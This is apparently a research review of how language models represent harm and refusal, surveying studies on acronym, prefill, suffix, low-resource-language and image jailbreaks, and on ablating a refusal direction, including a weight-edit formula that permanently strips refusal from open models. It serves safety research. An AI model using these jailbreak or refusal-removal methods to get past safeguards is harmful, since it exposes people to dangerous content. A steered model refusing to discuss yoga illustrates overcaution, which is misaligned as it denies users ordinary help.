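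Reaching the end of a sentence may sometimes be enough for a model to start refusing. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the initials of a nonsense phrase spelled "bomb" and the user asked how to make one. The model put the letters together without first representing the request as one about bombs, which was a recognition failure. It wrote the word and began to give instructions. Features that promote grammatical and consistent text then pushed it to complete the sentence, and it refused only at the start of the next one. This is one prompt on one model, but the recognition failure became an action failure within a single answer.

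Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, changed even less. They collected the first words of refusals, such as "I", from four models and forced each model to begin every answer with one of its own. Under eight kinds of jailbreak, the models produced much less harmful text but remained useful on harmless requests. Harmful and harmless requests got the same kind of forced word, so the rest of the input must have determined whether the model refused or helped. These jailbreaks had not removed every distinction between harmful and harmless requests, although an experiment on outputs can't show where in the model the distinction lies.

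### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

To find out which tokens matter for refusal, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, used activation patching. They ran a harmless request through the model, saved its activations at chosen tokens, and substituted them while the model processed a harmful request of the same length. The effect of the substitution is

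effect = *P*(comply | activations replaced) − *P*(comply)

For example, if the probability of complying rises from 0.02 to 0.70, the effect is 0.68. In six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, replacing activations at the template tokens after the request had a much larger effect than replacing those at the request itself. Part of the difference may come from position alone, because the model predicts the first word of its reply at the last template token. But the experiment shows that the models use the information at these tokens.

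Patching replaces everything at a token at once, including any signal of harm and any signal to refuse. Zhao and colleagues separated the two signals. They first deleted the template tokens after the user's request and counted refusals on AdvBench.

| Model | Refusals with template tokens | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 100.0% | 85.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 96.0% | 58.9% |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 98.0% | 81.3% |

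The tokens clearly strengthen refusal, though most refusals survive without them. Without the marker that ends the user's turn, a model may continue writing the user's message instead of answering it. A list of refusal phrases would count that as a failure to refuse, which may explain some of the drop. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) gives examples of a newer reasoning model, STAR-1, refusing with its template and complying without it, but these are selected cases that don't show how often this happens.

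Zhao and colleagues next compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last template token. The useful cases were harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last request token, the accepted harmful requests resembled other harmful requests, but at the last template token they resembled harmless requests that the model had accepted. Wrongly refused requests showed the opposite pattern. Activations at the first position therefore seem to reflect mainly whether a request is harmful, and those at the second whether the model will refuse it.

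This is still a correlation, so they took a difference-in-means direction from each position and steered the model with it. Both directions can make a model refuse harmless requests. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the harmfulness direction produced refusals in up to 94% of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100%, so counting refusals alone could not distinguish the two.

To distinguish perceived harm from refusal, the test followed each request, such as how to kill the lights in a room, with a question about whether the request could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". If a direction represents harmfulness, adding it should change "No" to "Certainly". If it only promotes refusal, the answer should stay "No", because "No" is itself a kind of refusal.

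| Request | Normal answer | Steering on harmfulness | Steering on refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Adding it shifts answers to "Certainly" | Adding it mostly leaves "No" |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtracting it shifts answers to "No" | Subtracting it does not produce "No" |

The harmfulness and refusal directions had opposite effects on harmless requests in Qwen2, and the other models gave similar results. Steering along the harmfulness direction changes the model's stated judgement, which answers the objection that a model might not use the information a probe finds. It also makes it less likely that the direction only detects topics, though a direction for "dangerous topic" might pass the same test. How strongly the judgement controls refusal varies by model. In Llama-2 and Qwen2, steering along the harmfulness direction produced far fewer refusals than steering along the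 refusal direction.

The reply-inversion test used ordinary requests, not prefilled answers, but its result also bears on prefilling. A prefill comes after the request, and later tokens can't affect earlier ones, so it can't change any activation at the request's tokens. Any harmfulness signal at the end of the request therefore stays the same, however long the prefill is. A compliant opening can only change how much of that signal later tokens use. In this sense, a model that would have recognised a plain harmful request still represents it as harmful while it complies.

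That guarantee does not hold for attacks that rewrite the request. Zhao and colleagues built a classifier from the harmfulness reading and applied it to harmful requests that the models had accepted. The table gives the share of these requests that the classifier still labelled harmful.

| Accepted harmful requests | Llama-2-7B-Chat | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Qwen2-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With an optimised suffix | 100.0% | 91.0% | 100.0% |
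| Inside a jailbreak template | 100.0% | 100.0% | 53.5% |
| Reworded to persuade | 41.6% | 65.0% | 75.0% |
| Plain | 93.9% | 59.3% | 54.6% |

Suffix attacks, like prefilling, aim to make the model's response open affirmatively, and the harmfulness signal nearly always remained under these attacks. It remained far less reliably in other cases. Every request in the table was harmful, so random guessing would have caught half of them, and the classifier did little better on plain requests to Qwen2. Qwen2 may not have recognised many of the missed requests as harmful, or the fixed threshold may suit it badly. The same uncertainty applies to jailbreaks in low-resource languages.

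Leong and colleagues had earlier found that common jailbreaks disturb what a harmfulness probe detects at the template tokens. If those tokens mainly encode refusal, as Zhao and colleagues argue, the probe may have detected a loss of refusal rather than a failure to recognise harm.

### Reasoning models that drop the refusal at the last moment

In reasoning models, a fixed marker separates the written-out thinking from the answer. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on 256 examples to predict from an activation whether the model would refuse. They tracked the probe's output, which they called the refusal score, token by token through the thinking.

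In models that often comply with harmful requests, such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the score rose during the thinking and settled at about the level of related models that behave more safely. It then fell sharply over the last few tokens, at the marker that closes the thinking. Models with a better safety record, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

The curve alone is weaker evidence than it looks, because the refusals and normal answers in the probe's training data differed in topic as well as outcome. The refusals came from AdvBench and the normal answers from a collection of everyday conversations. A high score in the middle of the thinking could mean that the model is inclined to refuse, or only that it is writing about something dangerous. The closing marker is the same whatever the topic, so a probe that detected only topic might also score lower there.

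The interventions are more convincing because their results are based on the models' actual answers, and so hold even if the probe partly tracked topic. Yin and colleagues studied attention heads, the parallel units within a layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. They measured how much each head raised or lowered the refusal score at the point of the drop, and found a small number, mostly in later layers, that lowered it strongly. Ablating 3% of the heads brought attack success rates below 10%. The models evidently could refuse, and these heads were helping to prevent it. However, the scoring counted only harmful answers as successful attacks, so meaningless text would have passed as safe. Yin and colleagues rescaled the activations to keep the models from breaking down in this way.

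In a second test, they cut the thinking short and made the model answer immediately. The drop shrank and the model refused more often, so the long thinking seems to contribute to the problem. Such suppression might also explain why re-inserting the header worked less well on the same DeepSeek model, even though Zhang and colleagues' probe still detected harm there.

### Asking the model

Researchers could suspect from models' outputs alone that they still register harm. In *LLM Self Defense* (2023), Phute, Helbling and colleagues proposed having a language model judge whether a generated answer is harmful. When Zhang and colleagues used the same idea as a baseline, Gemma identified its prefilled answer as harmful in 99.2% of the AdvBench cases. *Why Not Act on What You Know?* (2025) uses the term "detection-generation discrepancy" for models generating content they can identify as harmful,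 and reports a defence that stopped 99% of jailbreaks on average.

Like re-inserting the header, the question gives the model a fresh start, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the harm was affecting its predictions a moment earlier. The method also worked poorly on reasoning models in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Even so, it would have given researchers a reason to doubt the simplest interpretation of prefilling a year before Qi and colleagues published their divergence curve, which prefilling transcripts alone did not. Researchers could not have learned from any set of answers that harmfulness and refusal lie along separate directions, or that a few attention heads suppress the refusal just before the answer begins.

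## Jailbreaks in other languages and the shared refusal direction

In 2023, two groups reported that OpenAI's chat models often answered harmful requests in languages such as Zulu and Bengali after refusing the same requests in English. Both groups had access only to the models' outputs. Later work on open models found a direction in the activations that controls refusal in many languages. The earlier outputs had given little reason to expect this. Researchers still disagree about why translated requests so often fail to trigger a refusal.

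### Translated requests

In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) translated the 520 AdvBench requests with Google Translate, gave them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. People then labelled each answer as harmful, a refusal or unclear.

| Language | Harmful | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Ukrainian | 2.3% | 96.0% | 1.7% |
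| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guaraní | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |

The last four are low-resource languages, meaning little digital text exists in them. The paper's best-known figure, a 79% success rate, counts an attack as successful if a request works in at least one of the four. If the four attempts were independent and succeeded at the rates in the table, at least one would work 84% of the time, so the 79% comes largely from having several attempts.

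GPT-4 refused almost no requests in Hmong, but two thirds of its answers were unclear. It often named the language or translated the request instead of responding. Sometimes it misread the request, for instance by taking a hacking "script" to be a play. Counting refusals can therefore give a very different result from counting harmful answers in the same language, and most of the later studies count refusals.

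For *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (2023), Deng, Zhang and colleagues had native speakers translate 315 harmful requests into nine languages. They called a language high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and low-resource if less than 0.1%. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of the requests in English, 3.6% in high-resource languages and 10.2% in low-resource ones. For ChatGPT, the figures were 0.6%, 4.3% and 14.9%.

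Both groups tested the same version of GPT-4, and most of the gap between 10% and 53% probably comes from their choice of languages. In Bengali, which both tested, GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 13.3% of the requests in one study and 12.7% in the other. The studies used different requests, but the similar rates suggest that poor machine translation was not the main cause, at least in Bengali.

### Three possible mechanisms

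Yong and colleagues explained their result as "mismatched generalization", Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt's term for when a model's abilities extend to inputs that its safety training doesn't reach. Deng and colleagues similarly wrote that models acquire their languages in pretraining, and that later safety training does not regulate them properly. Both explanations concern the coverage of safety training and leave open what happens inside a model when it answers a Zulu request. Yong and colleagues say that they show how the attack works but not why.

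At least three mechanisms would produce the same outputs. But they would lead to different results if researchers could find whatever produces refusal in English and then remove it or switch it on while the model handles another language.

| Mechanism | Remove the English mechanism and ask in Thai | Switch it on and ask in Zulu |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned refusal separately in each language | It still refuses | Little changes |
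| The model learned refusal only in English | Nothing changes, because it never refused | Little changes |
| One mechanism serves all languages, but some requests trigger it only weakly | It stops refusing | It refuses more |

GPT-4 refused 96% of the Ukrainian requests and even some in Zulu, which was already evidence against the idea that refusal exists only in English. The outputs didn't show which of the other two ideas was right. If GPT-4's safety training contained little Ukrainian, the Ukrainian refusals must have carried over from other languages, but outsiders didn't know how much Ukrainian it contained.

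As a remedy, Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT generate safety examples in many languages and fine-tuned it on them, which lowered its rate of unsafe answers by 6.2 percentage points. This drop is equally consistent with the model learning a new refusal for each language and with it learning to trigger an existing one more reliably.

### A direction that turns refusal off and on

Switching off refusal by changing a model's internals became practical in June 2024, when Arditi and colleagues published their work on the refusal direction. They studied 13 chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families, with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion weights. Developers had trained some on example answers and others on preferences, so the result does not depend on one training method.

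To remove refusal, Arditi and colleagues ablated each model's difference-in-means direction at every layer and token, so that no part of the model could use it. The unmodified models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from the JailbreakBench test set, but after ablation most refusals disappeared and the models gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction at a single layer was enough to induce refusal. Gemma-7B then declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

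The ablation can also be made permanent. Each layer adds its results to a token's activation by way of weight matrices. For each such matrix *W*, one computes

*W′* = *W* − *r̂* *r̂*ᵀ*W*

where *r̂* is the refusal direction with length one. The edited matrix can no longer write anything along *r̂*, so the edited model behaves exactly like the original under ablation. The edit needs no harmful answers to train on, and for a model with 70 billion weights it cost less than five dollars.

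Arditi and colleagues compared edited models on 159 harmful requests from the HarmBench test set, with and without the system prompt, an instruction that developers place before the conversation.

| Model | Attack success, unedited | Edited, with system prompt | Edited, without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
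| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

The edited models scored about as well as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics. They did somewhat worse on TruthfulQA, which includes questions on misinformation and stereotypes where the right answer is sometimes close to a refusal.

The Llama-2 rows are a problem for the strongest reading of the paper's title. An edited model cannot represent the refusal direction, yet a system prompt with safety guidelines still prevented most harmful answers, so the prompt's effect must not depend on that direction. Later studies found that refusal involves more than one direction, though a single one is enough to control it in most of these tests.

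Arditi and colleagues appended an optimised suffix to harmful requests and measured the smallest Qwen model's activation along the refusal direction. The activation fell to about the level of harmless requests, whereas it stayed high with a random suffix. The attention heads that contributed most to the direction had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. The experiment covered only one suffix on one model, but it is an example of a jailbreak that leaves the refusal mechanism in place and keeps it from being triggered. Translating a request might also keep the mechanism from being triggered.

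### The same direction in other languages

Wang and colleagues tested this in 2025. They translated Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into 13 other languages and set aside 572 harmful requests in each of the 14 languages for testing. The table shows the share of these requests that each of three models did not refuse.

| Model | English | Spanish | Japanese | Korean | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
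| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.9% | 2.4% | 25.0% | 29.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.6% | 8.7% | 22.2% | 23.4% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.4% | 2.6% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 56.6% |

Yoruba fits the pattern seen in 2023, when models refused less often in languages with little text online. Japanese fits it less well, because Llama complied with a quarter of the requests in Japanese even though there is plenty of Japanese text online. The amount of text in a language is at best a rough guide to whether a model will refuse in it.

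Removing the direction computed from English prompts then made the models comply in the other languages too. When Wang and colleagues instead removed a direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai prompts, compliance approached or exceeded 90% in every language where the model had normally refused. In Yoruba, Gemma's compliance rose from 58% to more than 90%. Adding a direction had the opposite effect. The English one made Gemma refuse every request in most languages and reduced its compliance in Yoruba to 28%.

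We would expect these results if the models had a single refusal mechanism that some requests trigger weakly. Removing a direction found in German stopped the models from refusing in Thai, which should not have happened if they had learned to refuse in Thai separately. Wang and colleagues also compared the directions and found them roughly parallel across languages.

Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language among the 14. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, using Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied.

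| Language | No change | English direction removed | English direction added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 99.8% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 97.7% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 99.1% | 43% |

In Tajik, the model refused only 8% of the requests, and removing the English refusal direction eliminated nearly all of those refusals. So the few refusals in Tajik depended on the same direction as refusals in English.

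In the reverse test, by contrast, removing a direction computed from Bashkir prompts left English compliance almost unchanged, at 5.9%, and lowered Bashkir compliance to 72.2%. Ivanova concludes that directions from languages where the model rarely refuses do not reliably affect refusal in any language. The Tajik results don't quite support that, since removing the Tajik direction raised compliance from 24.7% to 71.9% in Belarusian and from 4.9% to 33.2% in English.

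A poor estimate of the Tajik and Bashkir refusal directions could explain the weak results. The method Ivanova followed discards harmful prompts that the model isn't inclined to refuse, which would leave few to average in those languages. The refusal signal may also lie elsewhere in the network. The Bashkir and English directions were unrelated at the layer where Ivanova extracted them, but were more similar at later layers. Neither explanation requires a separate refusal mechanism for Tajik or Bashkir. However, the study covers only one model, and Ivanova was not fluent in the three languages tested and checked the translations through related languages such as Farsi.

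Model outputs in 2023 correctly suggested that refusal carries over to new languages less well than the ability to answer. They gave no reason to prefer a shared mechanism to separate ones, and the usual advice to collect safety data in more languages is consistent with either. Testing outputs after changing the training could have helped. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Poppi and colleagues in which harmful fine-tuning in one language weakened safety in others. That result points to something shared without measuring a direction, but the experiment required changing the model's weights, which nobody outside OpenAI could have done freely with GPT-4.

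### How far harmful prompts stand apart

Wang and colleagues attribute the shared refusal mechanism's failure in Yoruba to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts. In English, the model's activations on the two kinds of prompt form distinct groups, but in other languages the groups lie closer together. Harmful requests that the model answered tended to fall between them.

They measured this with the silhouette score. For each prompt, let *a* be its average distance to prompts of its own kind and *b* its average distance to prompts of the other kind. The score is

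*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

and the average over all prompts describes how distinct the groups are. It is close to 1 for tight groups that lie far apart and close to 0 for groups that overlap.

| Language | Silhouette score in Llama-3.1-8B | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |

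English has the highest score and the lowest compliance, as the explanation requires. But Yoruba has the second-highest score, meaning that Llama separated harmful from harmless prompts better in Yoruba than in German by this measure, yet it complied with 82.9% of the harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. The same reversal appears in Qwen2.5-7B but not in Gemma.

Wang and colleagues attribute the odd score to harmful prompts in Yoruba being bunched tightly together. They may well be right, because tight groups make *a* small and raise the score even if the distance between them is modest. The silhouette score is therefore the wrong measure for predicting refusal. A model refuses when an activation lies far enough along a particular direction, and two groups can be clearly distinct while both fall short of that point.

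In Ivanova's larger Qwen model, the scores follow compliance more closely. They are 0.356 for English, 0.169 for Belarusian, 0.085 for Yoruba, 0.065 for Tajik and 0.046 for Bashkir. So the Yoruba anomaly isn't universal, but in two of the three models that Wang and colleagues measured, it is large enough to make weak separation doubtful as a full explanation.

### A clear signal below the threshold

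Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, looked instead at position along the refusal direction. They extended the prompts to 23 languages and tested the same three models as Wang and colleagues. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. In the low-resource languages they refused only 9.8% of harmless requests, so the refusals weren't random.

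Aziz and colleagues computed one direction from all ten high-resource languages. Removing it at a middle layer reduced the refusal rate in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in Gemma and Llama. They then scored each prompt in a low-resource language by how far its activation lay along this direction.

The AUC (area under the curve) measured how well the scores separated harmful from harmless prompts. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including several where the models refused fewer than half of the harmful requests. But harmful prompts had lower scores in low-resource languages.

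A model can separate the prompts well and still rarely refuse. Suppose, for example, that it refuses whenever a prompt scores above 50.

| Language | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts refused | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 90, 80, 75, 70, 60 | 30, 25, 20, 10, 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.00 |
| Swahili | 60, 45, 40, 35, 20 | 30, 25, 15, 10, 5 | 1 of 5 | 0.92 |

In Swahili, the five harmful and five harmless prompts form 25 harmful-harmless pairs. The harmful prompt scores higher in 23 of them. In the other two, the harmful prompt that scores 20 is paired with the harmless prompts that score 25 and 30. The AUC is therefore 23/25 = 0.92. But the AUC depends only on the order of the scores, while refusal depends on how high they are, and only one harmful prompt scores above 50.

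A threshold of 32 would catch four of the five harmful prompts in Swahili and none of the harmless ones. Keeping the old threshold and adding 18 to every score would have the same effect. Neither a lower threshold nor a larger addition could catch the fifth harmful prompt, which scored 20, without also refusing two harmless ones.

When Aziz and colleagues added the refusal direction at increasing strength, refusal in low-resource languages recovered, though it peaked at a higher strength than in high-resource languages. One or two labelled examples of each class in the new language were often enough to improve a classifier's threshold considerably.

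They turned this into a defence. A small classifier decides whether a prompt is harmful, and the program adds the refusal direction for harmful prompts and removes it for harmless ones. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, the average refusal rate in low-resource languages rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests, and only from 9.8% to 12.7% for harmless ones. Without those examples, the defence made Llama worse than no defence, as one would expect if the threshold from high-resource languages was badly placed for that model.

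Combining the reported refusal rates with the breakdown of failures gives these approximate shares of all harmful requests in the six low-resource languages.

| Model | Refused | Classifier called it harmless | Direction added, still not refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 91% | 9% | under 1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63% | 12% | 25% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 26% | 26% |

The threshold example fits Gemma well, because pushing a request along the refusal direction nearly always produces a refusal. Qwen, however, still didn't refuse a quarter of the harmful requests after the push, so low scores along the direction can't be the whole explanation for that model. Either the push was too small, or these languages also weaken a later step in producing the refusal.

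### Recognition or action

Aziz and colleagues claim in their title that failures in low-resource languages are action failures, in which the model represents the harm but doesn't refuse. The evidence supports the more careful claim in their abstract, that a complete absence of information about harm cannot explain many of the failures.

Aziz and colleagues took activations at the final token of the prompt. In the models that Zhao and colleagues studied, the last template token reflected mainly whether the model would refuse. Removing what Aziz and colleagues call a harmfulness direction also stopped refusal. For both reasons, it may be close to the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, who warned that theirs might represent "harm", "danger" or nothing with a simple name. A low score at the final token could therefore mean that the model failed to recognise the harm, or that it recognised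 the harm but failed to refuse. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their own measurements.

The choice of harmless prompts also matters. Those in this dataset are everyday instructions, so a model could separate a request about bombs from one about yoga by a few familiar words rather than by their meaning. Ifebi and colleagues built a harder comparison by pairing each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of the same structure, such as a letter that incites violence and a letter that encourages peace. They translated both into 18 languages in four tiers, from the best resourced to the least, and tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Aya-Expanse-8B, a model built for multilingual use.

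Ifebi and colleagues divide refusal into two stages, recognition and action. It can fail at either stage, and it fails at action when the refusal signal is too weak to cross the threshold. In the third tier of languages, which includes Hindi and Swahili, linear probes usually distinguished harmful from harmless prompts well (AUC of at least 0.85), even where the models often complied. Ifebi and colleagues interpret this as a refusal signal that stayed below the threshold. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the late layers of all three models, so the models seem not to have recognised the harm.

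This partly conflicts with Aziz and colleagues, who found every language, including Yoruba, well above chance in two of the same models. The studies used different harmless prompts, and Aziz and colleagues measured at middle layers rather than late ones. Both results could be correct if the models detect the general topic of a Yoruba request but not whether it is for or against violence.

There are also signs that the models barely understand Yoruba. Aziz and colleagues used a multiple-choice knowledge test, on which guessing scores 25%, to check that their defence did no damage. Before any intervention, the three models scored between 23% and 28% in Yoruba. A low score on a hard test doesn't prove that a model can't read the language, but a model that can't follow a question about history may not understand a request for a weapon well enough to recognise it as harmful or to give much useful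 help.

That possibility is hard to check from the published rates, because Wang and colleagues, Ivanova, and Ifebi and colleagues all count any answer that isn't a refusal as compliant. By this measure, Llama complied with every Yoruba request in the tests by Ifebi and colleagues, but it is unclear how many of the answers would have helped anyone. In Ivanova's Belarusian tests, which have both measures, the model complied with 24% of the requests but gave harmful answers to only 16%.

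Ifebi and colleagues changed only the script, writing Chinese requests in Latin letters, and Llama's compliance reached 97%, compared with an average of about 8% for ordinary translations into well-resourced languages. They conclude that changing the script destroys the representation of harm before it can reach the refusal mechanism. The filter for incoherent answers checked each answer's language, length and characters, but not whether it addressed the request, so some of the 97% may be answers in which the model misunderstood the request.

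Their geometric evidence is less convincing. They trained a separate probe in each language and found that the probes for low-resource languages were nearly at right angles to the English one. But even the German, French, Spanish and Chinese probes were 40 to 65 degrees from the English one, whereas Wang and colleagues had found that the average differences were roughly parallel across languages. With 770 prompts and several thousand dimensions, many different probes can fit the same data, so a wide angle between two probes does not necessarily mean that the model represents harm differently in those languages.

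Ifebi and colleagues measured harm and refusal separately, taking the harm signal at the end of the request and the refusal signal after it. If the main problem were failure to recognise harm, languages with a weaker harm signal should also have a weaker refusal signal. That was true in Qwen, where the correlation across languages was +0.53. In Llama it was −0.68 and in Aya −0.79, so languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal. The correlations are imprecise because they cover only 18 languages, but the gap between Qwen and the other two models is large enough to suggest that models which fail in the same languages may do so for different reasons.

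## Images that weaken refusal and the activation shifts they cause

In 2023 and 2024, researchers found that chat models that accept images often answered harmful requests they would have refused as plain text. In some tests the image contained the harmful part of the request, and in others it was blank. Comparing a model's outputs with and without an image cast doubt on the first explanation, which was that learning to handle images had made the language model forget its safety training. These comparisons couldn't show what the image does inside the model, and researchers who measured activations have since reached conflicting conclusions.

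### How a language model receives an image

A vision-language model usually has three parts. An image encoder turns a picture into lists of numbers, a projection layer converts these lists into the format the language model uses for tokens, and the language model processes them together with the user's text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Images are Achilles' Heel of Alignment*, write this as

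*y* = *M*([*W* · *E*(*i*), *t*])

where *i* is the image, *t* the text, *E* the encoder, *W* the projection layer, *M* the language model and *y* the answer. The image reaches the language model as a run of extra tokens that don't correspond to any words.

Developers usually start with a language model that has already had safety training on text, then train the combined system on tasks such as captioning pictures and answering questions about them. Some adjust all the language model's weights. Others train a small set of added weights (LoRA), or freeze the language model and train only the parts that connect it to the image encoder.

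### Refused as text, answered with an image

Two widely used test sets move the harmful content from the text prompt into an image. FigStep prints the harmful instruction in the image and pairs it with a harmless-sounding text prompt. MM-SafetyBench covers 13 kinds of prohibited request and uses generated pictures, printed words or both. *The VLLM Safety Paradox* (Guo, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) reports attack success rates for six open models, ranging from 32.2% to 65.6% on FigStep and from 60.2% to 86.9% on MM-SafetyBench.

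These tests change two things at once because they move the harmful content from the text to the picture. Li and colleagues left the harmful text unchanged and only added an image. They used 750 harmful instructions, with either a blank image or a real picture related to the request. The table shows the share of harmful answers.

| Model | Language model before visual training | Text only | Blank image | Harmful image |
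|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (all weights trained) | 28.9% | 26.1% | 54.1% | 68.1% |
| MiniGPT-v2 (LoRA) | 0.1% | 8.7% | 34.0% | 43.9% |
| MiniGPT-4 (frozen) | 0.1% | 2.8% | 8.8% | 23.5% |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 7.5% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 30.7% |
| GPT-4V | 1.1% | 4.8% | 3.9% | 7.2% |

Adding even a blank image to requests doubled LLaVA's rate of harmful answers. The same change didn't have this effect on GPT-4V, so accepting images doesn't inevitably cause this weakness.

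*Unraveling and Mitigating Safety Alignment Degradation of Vision-Language Models* (Liu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) reported an even larger gap. One of its test sets, VLSafe, pairs malicious requests with harmless photos that aren't needed to answer them. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 1.9% of the requests with no image, 5.5% with a caption in place of the photo, 56.9% with a blank image and 61.5% with the photo. Most of the increase on this test therefore came from the presence of an image rather than from what the photo showed.

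### Did visual training erase the refusals?

Zong, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Fine-Tuning at (Almost) No Cost*, proposed that visual training makes a language model forget its safety training. To test this, they gave language models the same text-only prompts before and after visual training. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase.

| Language model → vision-language model | AdvBench | AdvBench, told to open agreeably | Unsafe XSTest requests |
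|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B → LLaVA-1.5-7B | 3.3% → 6.5% | 69.4% → 78.3% | 9.5% → 26.5% |
| Vicuna-13B → LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.4% → 2.1% | 49.8% → 74.2% | 5.5% → 10.0% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat → MiniGPT-v2 | 0.0% → 19.0% | 7.5% → 22.5% | 3.0% → 16.5% |

Every rate rose, so some forgetting occurred. Harmful training data seemed to be part of the cause, since a classifier flagged 247 unsafe examples in LLaVA's training set. But retraining LLaVA-7B without them lowered its AdvBench rate only to 5.8%, still above the original language model's 3.3%.

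Zong and colleagues then built VLGuard, a safety training set with 2,000 images. Adding it to the visual training reduced FigStep's success rate on LLaVA-1.5-7B from 90.4% to zero. This result is consistent with the forgetting hypothesis, but also with the possibility that the model had never learned to refuse when an image was present. Guo and colleagues found that models trained on VLGuard often refused to describe harmless pictures, so some of the improvement may be indiscriminate refusal.

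Forgetting is a weak explanation mainly because its effect is too small. Visual training raised LLaVA-7B's text-only rate on AdvBench by about 3 percentage points, whereas adding a photo raised its unsafe rate on VLSafe by about 60 points. In the tests by Li and colleagues, visual training didn't raise LLaVA's text-only rate at all. For MiniGPT-v2, the text-only increase was 8.5 points, about a fifth of the total increase with a harmful image.

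MiniGPT-4 is an even harder case for the hypothesis. Its developers had frozen the language model, so it couldn't forget anything, yet a harmful image raised its rate from 2.8% to 23.5%. (Its text-only rate was also slightly above that of the original language model. If the weights were identical, something else must have differed, perhaps the prompt format.)

These tests don't rule out a narrower version of the hypothesis. Visual training consists largely of helpful answers to questions about pictures, so it might teach a model to comply whenever there is an image while leaving its refusals on text mostly intact, which text-only tests would miss. MiniGPT-v2 and MiniGPT-4 used the same original language model in this comparison, but only MiniGPT-v2's visual training changed that model, and a blank image had a much larger effect on MiniGPT-v2. The two systems also differ in other ways, so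 this is only weak evidence for the narrower hypothesis.

Guo and colleagues also used activations to argue against forgetting. They plotted last-layer activations for safe and unsafe instructions. With text alone, the visually trained models separated the two groups almost as well as the original language models did, but with images the groups mixed. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* (Zou, Kang and colleagues, 2025) cites the paper by Guo and colleagues and JailBreakV-28K, a 2024 benchmark by Luo and colleagues, as evidence that language models lose very little safety on text. The figures from Zong and colleagues suggest that "very little" understates the loss for MiniGPT-v2.

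Safe and unsafe inputs with images may also mix because Guo and colleagues averaged their activations over image and text tokens together, while for text inputs they averaged over text tokens alone. Their test set pairs each safe picture with both a safe and an unsafe instruction. If a picture takes up 500 tokens and an instruction 25, the instruction contributes less than 5% of the average. The averages for the two inputs would then be nearly identical even if the model had recognised which one was harmful.

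The best evidence that the image itself matters still comes from behavioural tests. Running the same weights with and without an image holds any general forgetting constant, and the outputs still changed greatly. These tests correctly pointed to the input, but they didn't show whether the image stops the model from recognising the harm or only from acting on it.

### Image inputs in a region of their own

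Liu and colleagues suspected that image inputs produce activations unlike those the language model had learned to handle during safety training. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the top-layer activations at the last input token. Activations for inputs with an image, even a blank one, formed a separate region from those for text-only inputs.

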